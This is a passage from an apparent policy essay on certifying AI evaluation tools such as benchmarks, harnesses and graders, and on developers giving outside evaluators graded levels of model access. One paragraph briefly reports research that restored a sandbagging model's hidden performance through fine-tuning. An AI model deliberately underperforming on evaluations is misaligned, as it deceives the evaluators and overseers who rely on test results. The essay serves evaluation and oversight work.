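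Suppose a certifier did this for 100 tasks and allowed five rejections. If 16.4 percent of the tasks rejected correct solutions, as in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark would pass less than 0.1 percent of the time. A benchmark with 2 percent faulty tasks would pass about 98 percent of the time. These figures assume that a faulty task always rejects the engineer's solution, although an engineer might sometimes guess the missing detail. The certifier should also submit incomplete solutions to find tests that are too weak. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks mainly for that reason, including one that accepted a storage function that did nothing.

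Certifying a harness takes many more samples than certifying an HbA1c assay because a harness's results vary more. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five. The certifier also has to test the harness and benchmark together. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

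Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of a grader with about 200 calls before using it. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the evaluator should grade everything again. If the only change is that it grades everything more strictly or more leniently, the evaluator can adjust the scores.

### Renewal when tools change every day

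HbA1c assays also change between certificates, but AI tools change much faster. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so a certificate for one version could be out of date within hours. But most releases probably don't affect accuracy much. The same research found that one harness's scores did not improve significantly over 35 consecutive releases, although its token use nearly doubled.

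The reference runs can also become outdated. A certifier would want models whose weights never change, which rules out most commercial services and favors downloadable models. But a fixed model falls behind newer ones, and some faults in a task show up only when a strong model attempts it. Dan and colleagues ran strong agents on every task and examined their failures, which exposed 39 suspect tasks that a review of the instructions and tests had missed. A weaker agent might never have written a correct solution that the tests would wrongly reject.

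The permitted difference is hard to keep meaningful once the best models solve nearly every task. A benchmark's certificate should state the range of ability the benchmark can measure, just as an HbA1c certificate covers samples from 5 to 10 percent.

Yearly renewal would be much too slow. If a certifier had approved SWE-Bench Pro for a year when OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, the certificate would have had seven months left when OpenAI found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Renewal could depend on events instead:

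- Each new release of a harness goes through a short automated check, including reruns to measure chance variation.
- A failed check, a new grading model or a change to a benchmark's tests triggers a full examination.
- A new model that scores above the certified range also triggers one.
- A confirmed fault suspends the certificate at once, and the certifier notifies users so they can check past results.
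- Every certificate expires after six months, in case none of these events occurs.

A supplier could cheat on a short check by tuning its product to a fixed set of tasks, so the certifier should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. The certifier should also choose which release it examines, because letting manufacturers choose the lots to be tested has weakened NGSP's certificate.

### Who could issue it

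NIST already does some of this work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model to analyze results.

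NIST's testing program for AI models may be more useful to a certifier than the guides, because NIST keeps the test data secret and scores every submission the same way. The first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so NIST would need new material to cover dangerous capabilities. It would also have to test tools, not just models.

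The national institutes have more experience with dangerous capabilities. But the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover tests of AI agents, where harnesses matter most, or explain how to build a new evaluation. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

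Private standards bodies could write the requirements. NIST is preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing that it will submit to such a body as a proposal for a voluntary standard. Agreeing on a standard usually takes a long time, so it would be better if this one described how to examine a tool instead of setting limits for particular versions.

NGSP's structure would suit the certification of AI evaluation tools. Several national institutes could act as reference laboratories, and a small independent body could compare their results, set the limits and issue certificates. No institute should certify a tool it built.

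### A legal duty for tools that nobody sells

FDA could require certification of HbA1c assays because companies need its clearance to sell them for diagnosis. Many AI benchmarks and harnesses are free, and anyone can download and change them, so a regulator couldn't enforce certification of these tools by blocking their sale. Volunteers might also abandon a useful tool if publishing it brought legal obligations.

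The duty would work better if it fell on those who rely on the results. OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its decisions about safety and release. A law could require large developers to base such decisions only on results from certified tools, or to document how they or their evaluators checked the tools. The second option is necessary because new risks will require tests that nobody has certified yet. The documentation requirement should also apply to anyone who modifies a certified tool, because they become in effect its manufacturer. CLIA likewise holds the laboratory responsible for its results, whoever made the assay.

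Government purchasing could achieve part of this without a new law. NIST's center has agreed to support AI evaluation during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Agencies could ask bidders for scores from certified tools. Companies that sell benchmarks or testing software could also face a direct duty like the one FDA places on assay manufacturers, but a rule for sellers alone would give buyers a reason to choose free, uncertified tools.

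### The developer's duty to give access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its reasoning, including versions with fewer safeguards | The system prompt, an outline of the training data and information about safeguards | At least 20 business days |
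| AL2 | Also train the model on its own data and see the probabilities behind each output | Also a detailed account of how the developer tested the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result.

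Charnock and colleagues report that "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They match their three levels to these terms, but this is their own interpretation, and they note that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. The code is clearer about time and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

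This duty has to fall on the developer, because nobody else has the unreleased model. A clinical laboratory can reject a tube with too little blood, but it can't draw more from the patient. Evaluators should have a similar right to report that they had too little access to reach a conclusion, and the developer should not be able to present such a report as a pass.

Whether an evaluator has AL1 or AL2 access can decide the result of an evaluation. Taylor and colleagues restored a sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct example, and an evaluator with AL1 access could not do that training. An accreditor should therefore record the access level at which an evaluator passed its proficiency test, because a pass with AL2 access is weak evidence that the evaluator could find the same problem with only AL1 access.

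Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. The probabilities behind a model's outputs can reveal its size and design, and what evaluators learn about its safeguards could help attackers if it leaked. Giving access also takes staff time, and a four-week wait can delay a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, which are often hard to provide.

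Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements would make AL2 practical now. That seems right, because developers have already offered many elements of AL2 separately, including training on outside data. AL3 is less reasonable as a general requirement for now, because no outside evaluator appears to have tried it on a closed model.

### Cost, speed and reach

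| | Certifying tools | Testing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 404 hours of contracted engineers' time to repair SWE-Bench Pro, for the benefit of all its users | About 960 hours for each evaluator to investigate 20 models in depth |
| Speed | About 200 calls to check a new grader; much longer for a benchmark | Days for automated tests, weeks or months for deep investigation |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the tool, including developers' own teams | Accredited evaluators, whatever tools they use |
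| Main gap | Misuse of a good tool, and tests designed for one client | Faults in tools that the proficiency test did not involve |

The cost figures are only roughly comparable, because the 404 hours do not seem to include the project team's time or the cost of running the agents that looked for faults. But a tool needs only one examination per version, however many people use it, while the cost of proficiency testing rises with the number of evaluators and risk areas.

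Certification would also help small evaluators, which could use a certified benchmark without paying to validate it. But when an evaluator designs a test for a single client, the evaluator's own skill matters most.

If certification drives everyone toward the same few tools, any fault the certifier misses will affect more results. Developers will also have a stronger reason to train models for a certified benchmark. A certifier could reduce both risks by approving several independent benchmarks for each type of risk and requiring evaluators to use more than one. Evaluators would not necessarily have to run more tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.
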